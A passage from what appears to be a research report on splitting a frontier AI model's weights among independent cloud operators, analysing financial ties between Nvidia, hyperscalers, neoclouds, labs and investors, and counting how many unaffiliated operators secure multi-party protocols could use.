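| Five servers, honest majority | 2 | 3 |
| Four operators, all but one may collude | 3 | 1 |

An owner with three servers could use CoreWeave, Google and Microsoft, for example, and Nvidia's influence over CoreWeave alone would not reveal the weights. Replacing Microsoft with Nebius would give Nvidia financial ties to two of the three operators, and two shares are enough to rebuild the weights. The same limit applies to hardware, so Google and Microsoft would have to keep their shares on chips that Nvidia didn't make.

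Using the full allowance leaves no margin, because if Nvidia did get a share from CoreWeave, a single dishonest employee at Google could supply the second. A cautious owner would use fewer of these companies together because of Nvidia's financial ties, but would still consider each of them a possible operator on its own.

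## Ties through customers, AI labs and shared investors

Neoclouds depend on their largest customers as well as on Nvidia, and some of those customers could hold shares of a model's weights themselves. Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to the company's annual report, quoted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. If an owner had split a model's weights between the two companies that year, one holder would have depended on the other for two-thirds of its revenue.

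### Revenue from the largest customers

CoreWeave's reliance on a single customer peaked in 2025. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from its annual report, those for March 2026 from its quarterly report (CoreWeave, 2026), and those for September from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

| Company | Period | Largest customer's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 2023 | 35% |
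| CoreWeave | 2024 | 62% |
| CoreWeave | 2025 | 67% |
| CoreWeave | Quarter to March 2026 | 45% |
| CoreWeave | Quarter to September 2026 | 30% |
| Nebius | Quarter to September 2026 | 33% |

Microsoft was the largest customer in all three full years. Customers are labeled only by letter in the 2026 quarterly figures, and a letter can refer to a different company from one period to the next, so it is unclear whether the 30% customer is Microsoft.

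The percentage fell because CoreWeave's other business grew. Microsoft paid it about $3.4 billion in 2025, or $0.9 billion a quarter, and the largest customer in the September 2026 quarter paid about $1.1 billion. Losing its largest customer would be easier for CoreWeave to survive than in 2025, but it would still lose nearly a third of its revenue.

Private neoclouds rarely publish such figures. *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Nscale has signed contracts worth $103.4 billion, of which only about $2.6 billion is live. Most of Nscale's future income therefore depends on customers whose machines it hasn't yet switched on.

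These are some of the largest contracts:

| Cloud company | Customer | Value | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI | $300 billion | About five years |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Up to $11.9 billion | Ends October 2030 |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Up to $6.5 billion more | Ends May 2031 |
| CoreWeave | Meta | Up to $14.2 billion | Ends December 2031 |
| CoreWeave | Meta | $21 billion more | Signed March 2026 |
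| Nebius | Microsoft | $17.4–19.4 billion | Announced September 2025 |
| Nebius | Meta | About $3 billion | Five years, announced November 2025 |

Based on the contract value reported by TechInformed, Nebius's deal with Microsoft would bring in at least $3.5 billion a year if spread over five years. That is about six times what the whole company was earning when it signed, given the $146 million TechInformed reports for the September 2025 quarter. Oracle is much larger than any neocloud, but it too has taken on enough business from one customer to worry financial analysts, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026).

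### Capacity sold in advance

Most of these are "take-or-pay" contracts, which require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Committed contracts brought in 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in the March 2026 quarter. The company then had $98.8 billion of service still to deliver. It expected to deliver 36% of that within two years, another 39% over the next two years, and the rest by early 2033.

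So a cloud company can have many chips but none available to rent. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Michael Intrator, called near-term capacity "effectively sold out", and its finance chief said that several customers wanted each chip it brought online. A year earlier, Nebius's founder said it had sold everything available, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025), and Nebius told shareholders that it would have signed a larger contract with Meta with more capacity.

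This matters much less for a single copy of a model than for a public service. If a recent chip rents for $5 an hour, which is a guess, a rack of 72 costs about $0.8 million a quarter. If 2% of CoreWeave's $3.66 billion revenue in the September quarter again came from customers without long commitments, they paid about $73 million, enough to rent about 90 such racks. Other customers are using those chips but can give them up at short notice. Some contracts also let CoreWeave resell capacity that a customer has reserved. An owner willing to pay the going rate could probably get one rack within months.

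The public service would need 84,000 chips from each operator, at about $0.9 billion a quarter. That would make the model's owner one of CoreWeave's largest customers, and its contract might have to wait for new buildings. Using older chips instead would also be expensive. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that CoreWeave's older chips cost 30–50% more in the September quarter than in the previous one.

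A lab that already rents from several clouds could also put the shares on chips it has reserved. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which is enough for the three-server design. But OpenAI would have to take those chips away from research or from answering users, and the three suppliers would need sites near one another.

### When one share holder pays another

In the three-server design, a company that holds one share needs only one more to get the weights. If Microsoft and CoreWeave each hold a share, and CoreWeave has a 20% chance of giving in to Microsoft, its customer, then Microsoft has a 20% chance of getting the weights. An outsider with an independent 20% chance of persuading each company would have only a 4% chance of persuading both. A tie between two share holders is therefore more dangerous than an equally strong tie between a share holder and a company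 that holds no share.

Take-or-pay contracts limit this influence. If CoreWeave refuses to break the law, Microsoft can't respond by stopping payment halfway through a contract. Microsoft could choose not to renew, or it could sign its next large contract with another company, but CoreWeave has other customers waiting for the chips. A neocloud is in a stronger position to refuse now than it would be if there were a surplus of chips.

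On the other hand, CoreWeave needs customers to pay before it delivers the service. Customers' advance payments added $2.13 billion to its cash in the September quarter, more than its total operating cash flow of $1.98 billion. Intrator expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the next three months. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave plans to get most of its capital for 2027 from customers' prepayments and from hardware suppliers such as Nvidia. Some of its bonds were yielding more than 16%, so replacing a customer's prepayment with borrowed money would be very expensive. A customer has much more influence while CoreWeave is waiting for its next payment than after it has paid.

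Hyperscalers have similar ties to other neoclouds and to one another. Google guarantees leases for Fluidstack, whose landlords might otherwise struggle to borrow for construction. Meta rents chips from both Google and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Microsoft also resells neoclouds' capacity, which is a more serious problem than the financial ties because it could put Microsoft's and a neocloud's shares of the weights in the same building.

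There is no public evidence that a customer has used any of these ties to get another customer's data. Microsoft, like Nvidia, would risk a business that depends on customers' trust by trying. The ties make a request for such data easier to make and harder to refuse, but they don't give Microsoft a reason to make it.

### The labs' investors and competitors

Most of the largest hosts that a frontier lab could choose as operators own part of the lab, compete with it, or both. The table covers Anthropic and OpenAI. The supply relationships come mostly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026). The investments are the amounts companies announced, and later funding rounds will have changed the percentages.

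| Company | Ties to Anthropic | Ties to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investor (at least $8 billion) and main supplier | Investor (up to $50 billion, announced February 2026) |
| Google | Investor (at least $3 billion), main supplier and competitor | Competitor |
| Microsoft | Investor (up to $5 billion, announced November 2025); sells access to Anthropic's models | Investor (about 27% in October 2025) and main supplier |
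| Nvidia | Investor (up to $10 billion, announced November 2025) | Investor ($30 billion, February 2026) |
| Oracle | None found | Main supplier |
| SpaceX | Supplier since 2026 and competitor | Competitor |
| Meta | Competitor | Competitor |
| CoreWeave | Supplier since 2026 | Main supplier; gave OpenAI $350 million of its shares in 2025 |

SoftBank and AMD are also OpenAI partners, but they matter less here because neither is a major cloud provider. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as it installs AMD's chips and meets other targets.

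A lab that ruled out its investors and direct competitors could still find operators for a single copy. There is public evidence that twelve companies have or plan enough capacity for one. Under that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have to exclude Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which leaves CoreWeave, Oracle, Crusoe, Bitdeer, IREN, Nscale, Lambda, Firmus and ChronoScale.

The same rule leaves too few companies for a public service. Only five clearly have enough chips and rent them out, and without the same three, only Oracle and CoreWeave remain, one fewer than the three-server design needs. Nscale or IREN might become the third once their large sites are finished, but both have promised those sites to Microsoft.

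The rule may be too strict, because an investor has a reason to protect the lab. If Anthropic's weights leaked, Amazon's stake would lose value. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn money by selling access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million for these sales in 2025, or 8% of its revenue. These interests can change quickly, though. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models, until a renegotiation in April 2026 ended the payments.

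A competitor has more to gain from the weights than an investor does, since it could study them to improve its own models. Google is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Labs already accept this risk with unsplit weights. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from both Google and SpaceX. A lab that trusts a competitor's machines to run a complete model should be willing to trust that competitor with one share, provided that the other operators don't depend on that competitor.

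Whole copies of the weights are a bigger problem, because a company that has one doesn't need anyone else's share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models on their own services, where Anthropic may not control the machines. If Anthropic wanted to protect a model from these companies by splitting its weights, it would have to keep the model off their services and give up those sales.

### Lenders and state funds

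Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, often using the chips as security for the loans. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary that borrows the money, owns the chips and receives the payments from a particular group of customers. CoreWeave can use only what is left of those payments after running costs, fees and loan instalments. If the subsidiary doesn't pay, the lenders can take it over, along with its chips and contracts.

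Blackstone led CoreWeave's $7.6 billion loan in 2024 and was the main lender in an $8.5 billion loan in 2026. Other lenders in the 2024 loan included Carlyle, BlackRock, Coatue and CDPQ, which manages public pensions in Quebec. Funds like these look for many similar loans, so two neoclouds could easily owe money to the same one. SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, may also be connected to a lender of CoreWeave, an OpenAI supplier. In December 2025 it agreed to buy DigitalBridge, whose credit business took part in CoreWeave's first two chip-backed loans.

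Lenders normally have much less say over a company's daily work than its customers do. CoreWeave's loan terms limit further borrowing, dividends, mergers and asset sales, but don't give lenders a right to customers' data. Lenders become more powerful when a company needs new loans to keep operating. CoreWeave's interest bill for the September quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income. In October, Nebius took a 364-day, $3.5 billion loan from Citi whose interest margin rises every 90 days.

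One investor can also combine several roles. Magnetar, an investment firm, owned a significant part of CoreWeave and had a representative on its board until March 2025. At the end of 2024, its funds also held $438 million of CoreWeave's first chip-backed loan, about 22% of the amount outstanding. A person in that position could learn who CoreWeave's customers are and influence who runs it. The trading firm Jane Street is a CoreWeave customer and also bought a $1 billion stake in the company, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*. Neither role would give Jane Street access to another customer's machines.

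State funds raise a different concern, because a government might want the weights for reasons other than profit. Mubadala, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, was a lead investor in Crusoe's October 2025 funding round and also owns part of G42, the parent of Core42. If an owner gave shares of the weights to Crusoe, an American company, and Core42, an Emirati one, the same government would have a stake in both. That government could put strong pressure on Core42, which is based in its territory. It would have much less power over Crusoe, whose staff and machines are mostly under American law, but an intelligence agency could still use a board seat or a trusted employee there.

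### Index funds and common ownership

Index funds buy shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 largest in the United States. The three biggest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together own roughly a fifth of a typical large American company. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle therefore have many of the same owners. Economists call this common ownership, and some think it weakens competition.

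The theory is that managers try to please their shareholders. If a shareholder owns two competing companies, a price war between them only moves money from one of its holdings to the other and gives some away to customers. Economists express the effect as the weight *w* that company A's managers put on a dollar of company B's profit, compared with a dollar of their own:

*w* = Σ(*v*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ) ÷ Σ(*v*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ)

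Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the fractions of A and B that investor *i* owns, and *v*ᵢ is that investor's share of control over A.

Suppose that an index fund owns 10% of both companies, a founder owns 10% of A alone, and control matches ownership. The other owners' stakes are too small to affect the result much. Then *w* = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, so A's managers would value a dollar of B's profit at 50 cents. If the founder owns 40% of A, which is about what Larry Ellison owns of Oracle, *w* falls to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.06, and the dollar is worth 6 cents to them. The result depends heavily on who controls the company, which economists have to guess.

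Economists still disagree about whether common ownership weakens competition, and the best-known evidence is about airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that ticket prices on an average American route were 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, found that the link between common ownership and prices came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the formula for measuring common ownership, and not from who owned them. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that prices fitted ordinary competition better than a model in which companies cared about their common owners.

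The dispute over prices has little bearing on weight shares, whichever side is right. A manager can compete less hard simply by not cutting a price, without breaking a law or talking to anyone. To pool shares, particular people at two companies would have to agree to commit a crime, copy several terabytes each and keep it secret. An index fund that wanted this would have to ask for it, and its staff, who deal with thousands of companies, have no access to the machines.

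Shared investors also have different incentives here. A shareholder in several airlines gains when they all charge more, whereas an index fund that owns Amazon and Google indirectly owns part of Anthropic and would lose money if Anthropic's weights were stolen. But the studies that found no effect on prices shouldn't be reassuring, because two companies can compete fiercely for customers and still both obey a secret government order.

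### The most direct routes to pooled shares

The ties differ in how many people would have to cooperate to rebuild the weights. The ranking below assumes the three-server design and starts with the most direct tie.

| Rank | Tie | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two share holders use the same company's machines | Staff at that company copy both shares |
| 2 | One share holder is another's main customer or guarantor | The dependent company agrees to hand over its share |
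| 3 | One government has power or investments in two share holders | Each company obeys, or the government gets its own agents inside |
| 4 | Two share holders depend on one lender, supplier or private investor | Both companies agree, for someone who may have little use for the weights |
| 5 | The same index funds own part of two share holders | A fund asks both companies to commit a crime, and both agree |

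Nvidia's financial ties to neoclouds belong in the fourth row. Nvidia can also send software to every operator's chips, which is a more direct connection than any in the table but doesn't depend on its financial ties.

The rows are ordered by how direct each tie is, but a less direct tie can be more dangerous. An owner who mainly fears a foreign state should worry more about the third row than the second, because a state has a reason to steal the weights and Microsoft has no obvious one. A competitor that holds a share also has a motive, so an owner should be especially careful about giving the other shares to companies the competitor pays, including its suppliers.

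The owner can prevent the first problem with contracts that name the building and the operator, and the second by choosing a different pair of companies. Common lenders are harder to avoid, partly because many loans are private. Large listed American cloud companies all have index funds as shareholders, so an owner that treated this link as disqualifying would have to exclude them all to guard against the least likely route.

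## Counting unaffiliated operators

An owner could find thirteen independent operators or only one, depending on which of these ties it counts. The owner can make that choice explicit by drawing a graph. Each company that could hold a share is a point, and a line joins any two companies whose tie the owner considers too close. A set of companies with no lines between them is called an independent set, and the owner looks for the largest one.

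### An example with five companies

Suppose that companies A to E could each hold a share, and that four pairs have close ties:

| Line | Tie |
|---|---|
| A–B | B is A's main customer |
| B–C | B is C's main customer |
| C–D | C owns a fifth of D |
| D–E | D guarantees E's rent |

The largest independent set is A, C and E. No set of four is independent, because any four of these companies include both A and B or both C and D.

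Picking companies one at a time can give a worse result. If the owner starts with B, it has to rule out A and C and can then add only one of D and E, which gives two operators instead of three. Checking every combination avoids this problem. Five companies have 32 combinations and thirteen have 8,192, which a computer can check in well under a second.

Treating all connected companies as one group would count the whole chain from A to E as a single operator, even though A and E have no direct tie. Real companies have so many ties that this method would rule out nearly every company. *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (2026) describes a graph of 149 ties drawn from companies' public disclosures, in which every company had at least one tie. One large connected group formed around Nvidia and the hyperscalers, and it included sellers of food and household goods because of a tie between Amazon and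 Costco.

Adding or removing one line changes the size of the largest independent set by at most one, which limits the error that secret ties can cause. If the owner finds an independent set of seven, the true number could be as low as two only if the owner has missed at least five ties.

### Companies that link many operators

In the example, A and C have no dealings with each other, but B is the main customer of both. If A and C each hold a share in the three-server design, B could put pressure on both and get the weights without holding a share. A financier that owns part of A, C and E could do the same, and it wouldn't appear in the graph because it isn't a possible operator.

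Dauterman and colleagues describe a similar weakness in shared ledgers, where many organisations each run a machine so that no single organisation controls the records. Some organisations hire the same specialist company to run their machines, so an attacker who breaks into that company could control a significant fraction of the ledger.

One way to handle a common financier is to draw a line between every two companies that depend on it. If it owns part of A, C and E, this adds three lines, and the largest independent set shrinks from three companies to two, such as A and D. A financier with stakes in *k* companies adds *k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2 lines, so eight stakes produce 28.

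Drawing all these lines allows only one of the financier's companies to hold a share, which is right when the threshold, *t*, is 1. For protocols that withstand more collusion, it is more accurate to leave the financier out of the graph and let up to *t* of its companies hold shares.

Nvidia is the most important common link among GPU clouds. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They then grouped organisations connected to many of the same others into clusters. In AI computing, Nvidia had the most ties to organisations outside its own cluster, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. Their dataset is free to use and would be a good place to look for links between operators. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had an error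 and four could no longer be checked. But the dataset can't include private deals, and it barely distinguishes small partnerships from large contracts.

### Thirteen candidates and three tests

Public evidence shows that twelve companies have, or plan to have, enough recent chips for one copy of a trillion-parameter model. Nebius is a thirteenth, because secwatch.observer lists it among the clouds receiving Nvidia's newest racks. Meta and SpaceX have little capacity to offer new customers, and many smaller clouds don't publish the size of their fleets.

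The owner can then apply one of three tests:

- **Lenient:** a line joins two companies only if one controls the other or the same parent controls both.
- **Middle:** a line also joins two companies if one owns at least 10% of the other, has invested or guaranteed at least $1 billion in it, or provides at least a quarter of its revenue, now or under signed contracts. If a third company has a tie this large to two candidates, as their part-owner, financier or main customer, those two get a line as well. Two companies that only invest in the same third company, or buy from it, don't.
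- **Strict:** a line also joins any two companies that share a major investor or a chip vendor, however small the tie.

Loans don't count, because too few of them are public. Index funds don't count as major investors, because they own part of every large listed company.

The limits of 10%, $1 billion and 25% are judgements, and real companies fall close to them. *NVIDIA Tops CoreWeave Stake with $2 Billion* (Jander, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave rose from about 6.3% to 11.5% in January 2026, crossing the 10% limit. Sean reports that CoreWeave's two largest customers provided 30% and 24% of its revenue in the September 2026 quarter. If Microsoft is the second of these, it falls just short of the 25% limit for that quarter. Over the first nine months of the year, the two largest customers provided 33% and 26%, so both would exceed the limit.

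| Company | Large ties to other candidates | Nvidia's investment or purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None found | None found |
| Google | None found | None found |
| Microsoft | Main customer of six companies below | None found |
| Oracle | Main customer of Crusoe | None found |
| CoreWeave | Microsoft | Large |
| Nebius | Microsoft | Large |
| IREN | Microsoft | Large |
| Lambda | Microsoft | Large |
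| Nscale | Microsoft | Below $1 billion |
| Crusoe | Microsoft, Oracle | Amount not public |
| Firmus | None found | Amount not public |
| Bitdeer | None found | None found |
| ChronoScale | None found | None found |

Several of Microsoft's suppliers are private or don't name their customers, so some of these lines are based on the size of announced contracts rather than published percentages.

### The counts

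The counts below are original calculations from these ties, not published figures. The second and third columns of numbers cover a public service for 10 million people. The list of five is Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which clearly have enough chips. The list of ten adds Nebius, IREN, Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe, which may have enough.

| Test | One copy, 13 candidates | Public service, 5 candidates | Public service, 10 candidates |
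|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| Middle | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the **lenient test**, all 13 companies count, because none is known to control another and so no lines connect them. If one bought another, the count would fall to 12.

Under the middle test, the owner can use seven operators with no lines between them: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Firmus, Bitdeer and ChronoScale. Microsoft and its six suppliers all have lines between them, so the owner can use only one company from that group. It could replace Microsoft with any of the suppliers except Crusoe, which has a line to Oracle. OpenAI buys from both Oracle and CoreWeave, but its known contracts make up less than a quarter of the revenue CoreWeave has under contract, so Oracle and CoreWeave are assumed to have no line between them in the counts.

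Some of these seven are weak candidates. Firmus and ChronoScale plan to run recent chips but aren't known to be doing so yet, and SemiAnalysis couldn't test Bitdeer's service in 2025. If the owner considers only companies that already run recent racks, the count falls to five.

Treating shared customers and financiers as ties greatly reduces the number of unaffiliated operators. If the owner counted only direct ties between candidates, it would leave out Microsoft and either Oracle or Crusoe, and the largest set would have 11 companies. For a public service, expanding the list from five candidates to ten does not increase the count, because all five extra companies sell to Microsoft.

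Under this test, Microsoft's spending reduces the number of independent operators more than Nvidia's does, although Nvidia's money gets far more attention. Ignoring all of Microsoft's purchases would raise the result for one copy from 7 to 9. Ignoring only its contract with any one of CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Lambda or Nscale would raise it to 8, and no other single tie has a larger effect. Ignoring all of Nvidia's investments and purchases would leave it at 7, because every company with a large tie to Nvidia also depends on Microsoft.

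Under the strict test, a line joins every pair of companies because all thirteen buy chips from Nvidia, including Google and Amazon, which also design their own. The largest independent set is therefore a single company. A neocloud can't easily stop buying from Nvidia. Jander reports that CoreWeave's customers contractually require it to use Nvidia's chips.

The result depends entirely on Nvidia, and it changes if the owner considers only the chips that store each share. Google could keep its share on its TPUs, Amazon on its own chips and Oracle on AMD's, while a fourth company used Nvidia's. That gives an independent set of four for one copy. This count is the right one for an owner that worries about malicious drivers or firmware. But someone would first have to adapt the protocol to each type of chip, and the published systems mostly run on graphics chips.

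The owner could extend the strict test further up the supply chain, but the count would soon return to one because TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes chips for all four designers. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by their distance from AI's end users, and TSMC was the furthest away. The extended test would reject every pair of companies, so it couldn't help the owner choose between them. Dauterman and colleagues accept that complete separation is very hard to achieve with today's systems, and approximate it by using different organisations, clouds and hardware, and perhaps different locations. The middle test is closest to this, especially if the owner also varies the chips. An owner that fears court orders could add lines between companies under the same government, which would join Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

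### How many operators each protocol needs

The next table compares the results of the middle test with the number of companies each protocol needs. A spare is a company that can take over if an operator withdraws.

| Protocol | Companies needed | With one spare | One copy (7 available) | Public service (4 available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, no outside dealer | 2 | 3 | Enough, with a spare | Enough, with a spare |
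| Two servers and an outside dealer | 3 | 4 | Enough, with a spare | Enough companies, but too much data to send |
| Three servers, honest majority | 3 | 4 | Enough, with a spare | Enough, with a spare |
| Four servers, all but one may collude | 4 | 5 | Enough, with a spare | Enough, but no spare |
| Five servers, honest majority | 5 | 6 | Enough, with a spare | Not enough |
| Seven servers, honest majority | 7 | 8 | Enough, but no spare | Not enough |

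An outside dealer must not have close ties to any operator, because the two could recover the weights together. For example, Microsoft shouldn't be the dealer if CoreWeave is an operator, even if four other companies also hold shares.

Two servers can also work without a dealer. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a two-server system that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. It normally uses a dealer, but the two servers could generate the random material together, which would take more computing power before each run. This option requires one fewer company, so it suits an owner that has enough chips but too few independent operators. The weights in that system are public, and hiding them would require more computation.

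A spare can sometimes be a company with ties to one of the current holders. Suppose that Amazon, Google and CoreWeave hold the shares, and CoreWeave withdraws. Microsoft could replace CoreWeave, despite their tie, if Amazon and Google first refresh the shares so that CoreWeave's old one becomes useless. But Microsoft couldn't replace Amazon while CoreWeave still held a share. If the owner wants a single spare that could replace any of the three, it needs a company with no ties to any of them, such as Oracle.

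### Whether two or three rivals are enough

The main argument against worrying about these numbers is that an owner needs only two or three operators, and that a few large rivals are the best choice. Cryptographers have long relied on such rivalry. *Top-k Query Processing on Encrypted Databases with Strong Security Guarantees* (2015) and *SOCI^+* (2023) both describe two-server systems and assume that the cloud companies running the servers have business reasons not to collude.

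*MORSE* (2024) explains why rivals like Google and Microsoft would not want to be the first to send the other their share. If Google did, Microsoft could use the leak to take legal action and win over Google's customers. Microsoft would face the same risk if it sent its share to Google.

A simple calculation shows how strong this protection can be. Suppose that the weights are worth $1 billion to Google, and that being reported would cost it $10 billion in fines and lost business. If *r* is the chance that Microsoft reports the offer instead of accepting it, Google expects to gain only if

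(1 − *r*) × $1 billion > *r* × $10 billion,

which means *r* must be below 1/11, or about 9%. Google would have to be more than 90% sure that Microsoft would go along with the crime.

The owner can improve these odds by paying companies to report each other. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) describes a scheme for two cloud providers that might agree to return a false result. Each provider pays a deposit, and if only one cheats, the honest one receives most of the cheater's deposit. This works less well for weight shares because copying a share causes no errors in the model's answers, whereas a customer can sometimes detect a false result. A reward could still persuade a company to report an illegal offer it receives.

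The argument is right about the number of companies. Three well-chosen rivals are probably safer than seven small neoclouds that all need money from the same investor. But the argument has three weaknesses.

Rival operators may both want the weights. *MORSE* treats a leak as harming one company and helping the other, but by exchanging shares, Google and Microsoft could each get a complete copy of a frontier model and use it to improve their own models. Neither could then report the other without admitting its own part. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* points out that colluding parties are often competitors seeking extra profit. It also notes that their biggest problem is stopping each other from cheating, but they could reduce that risk by exchanging the shares a small piece at a time.

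Second, the rivals share interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft have both invested in OpenAI, which is also a major customer of Oracle and CoreWeave. If the owner draws a line between any two companies that invest in the same lab or are among its main suppliers, the largest independent set for a public service shrinks from four companies to two, such as Google and Oracle. That is too few for the three-server design. These lines may be unnecessary if the weights belong to the lab that links the companies, because its investors want to protect them. They make more sense for another developer, whose weights could help a lab that Amazon and Google both partly own.

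The largest companies also aren't simply rivals or partners. Cen and colleagues' clusters put Microsoft and Oracle with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google in a third cluster. *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* gives the tie between Amazon and Microsoft a weight of 0.64, not far below the 0.73 for CoreWeave and Nvidia, although Amazon and Microsoft compete and CoreWeave depends on Nvidia. A high weight in such a graph therefore isn't enough to show that one company could put pressure on another.

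Third, rivalry between two companies does not protect the shares from a hacker who breaks into both or a government that orders both to hand them over. To guard against these threats, the owner needs operators with different software, security staff and legal obligations. Three American hyperscalers may be more alike in those ways than their competition suggests.

### Where the shortage matters

There are enough companies for one copy of a model. The three-server design with a spare needs four companies, and seven pass the middle test, so the owner can reject the weakest candidates. Distance is a greater problem, because the sites have to be within about 50 km of one another for most users to tolerate the response time. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all have data centres in northern Virginia and could probably each set up a rack within that distance. Firmus, whose main projects are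 in Australia, would have to build or rent a site in northern Virginia.

The shortage is worse if the owner wants to withstand collusion among several companies. Under the faster, honest-majority protocols, withstanding any three colluders would require all seven companies that pass the middle test.

A lab that refuses to use its own investors or competitors has fewer choices. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to rule out Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three are investors in Anthropic, while Amazon and Microsoft are investors in OpenAI and Google is its competitor. That leaves five independent operators for one copy: Oracle, Firmus, Bitdeer, ChronoScale and any one of Microsoft's suppliers. Only Oracle has a long record as a major cloud company, unless the fifth is CoreWeave or another established neocloud.

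For a public service, the same rule leaves two operators: Oracle and one of Microsoft's suppliers, most likely CoreWeave. That is enough for a two-server protocol without a dealer, but it leaves no spare operator, and nobody has shown that such a protocol can serve millions of users. If Anthropic owned the model, both operators would also be major suppliers to OpenAI, its closest competitor.

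## How failures and mergers change the number of operators

The counts of seven operators for one copy of a model and four for a public service describe the market at the end of 2026. The owner needs its operators to stay separate for as long as the weights are worth stealing, because shares don't expire. If two operators copied their shares in 2026 and came under the same parent company in 2029, the parent could still combine the copies. A competitor might lose interest in a model after a year or two, once it had a better one, but a state that wants a capable model without safeguards might want an old one for longer.

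A merger can break the protection without any theft. In the three-server design, each operator lacks one of the three pieces of every weight. If operator A, which holds 614 and 802, buys operator B, which holds 802 and 621, the merged company has all three pieces and can add them to get the weight, 37. Its engineers can recover every other weight the same way, using only data on their own machines.

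The five-server design protects the weights against any two colluding operators. It still protects them after one merger, because the merged company has two shares and needs a third to rebuild them. After two mergers between different pairs, only three companies are left, and any two of them can rebuild the weights.

The effect on the market-wide count depends on which company disappears. If Amazon bought Bitdeer, the count for one copy would fall from seven to six. If Amazon bought Nebius, the count would stay at seven, because Microsoft and its suppliers together contribute only one operator, and Microsoft could still be that operator. CoreWeave could close without changing the count for the same reason. Firmus, Bitdeer and ChronoScale each add one operator, so the failure of a small company can reduce the count more than the failure of the largest neocloud.

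### Gartner's two forecasts

In October 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that companies might have to write off more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending by the end of 2030. It also predicted that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*).

Gartner calculates that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that. Hyperscalers can cover the shortfall from their other businesses for years, but neoclouds have to earn a return on AI soon. Gartner expects spending on rented AI infrastructure to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, about 38% a year. It considers this too slow for most providers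 to recover the cost of their chips before better ones replace them.

Gartner also thinks neoclouds are too alike. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Gartner analyst Will Sommer, who said that they all want to be "full-stack" (selling everything from machines to software) but can't all be.

The forecast is plausible, but 80% is probably a rough guess. A neocloud that earns 3% instead of 12% disappoints its investors but doesn't necessarily go out of business. Gartner's market figures also look low. In August, Gartner (2026) put worldwide spending on rented AI infrastructure at $42 billion for 2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic alone was spending about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. Either Gartner's category leaves out most of what AI labs pay their hosts, or its estimate is much too low. Neoclouds that mainly serve labs could then do better than Gartner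 expects.

EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026) distinguishes losing independence from closing. For someone splitting weights, a takeover may be worse than a closure, because the company's share may pass to a buyer that already holds another, whereas a company that closes can erase its share first.

Four months earlier, in June, Gartner (2026) made a more optimistic prediction that neoclouds would capture 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, because they offer good performance and prices and can keep customers' data inside one country. Both forecasts could be right, since the June forecast is about revenue and the later one is about the number of companies. A 20% share would be $53 billion a year. CoreWeave's latest quarterly revenue equals $14.6 billion a year, so four companies of that size could earn all of it even if hundreds of others disappeared.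 Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, quotes Gartner's advice to assume that AI supply will become "materially more concentrated" by the end of the decade.

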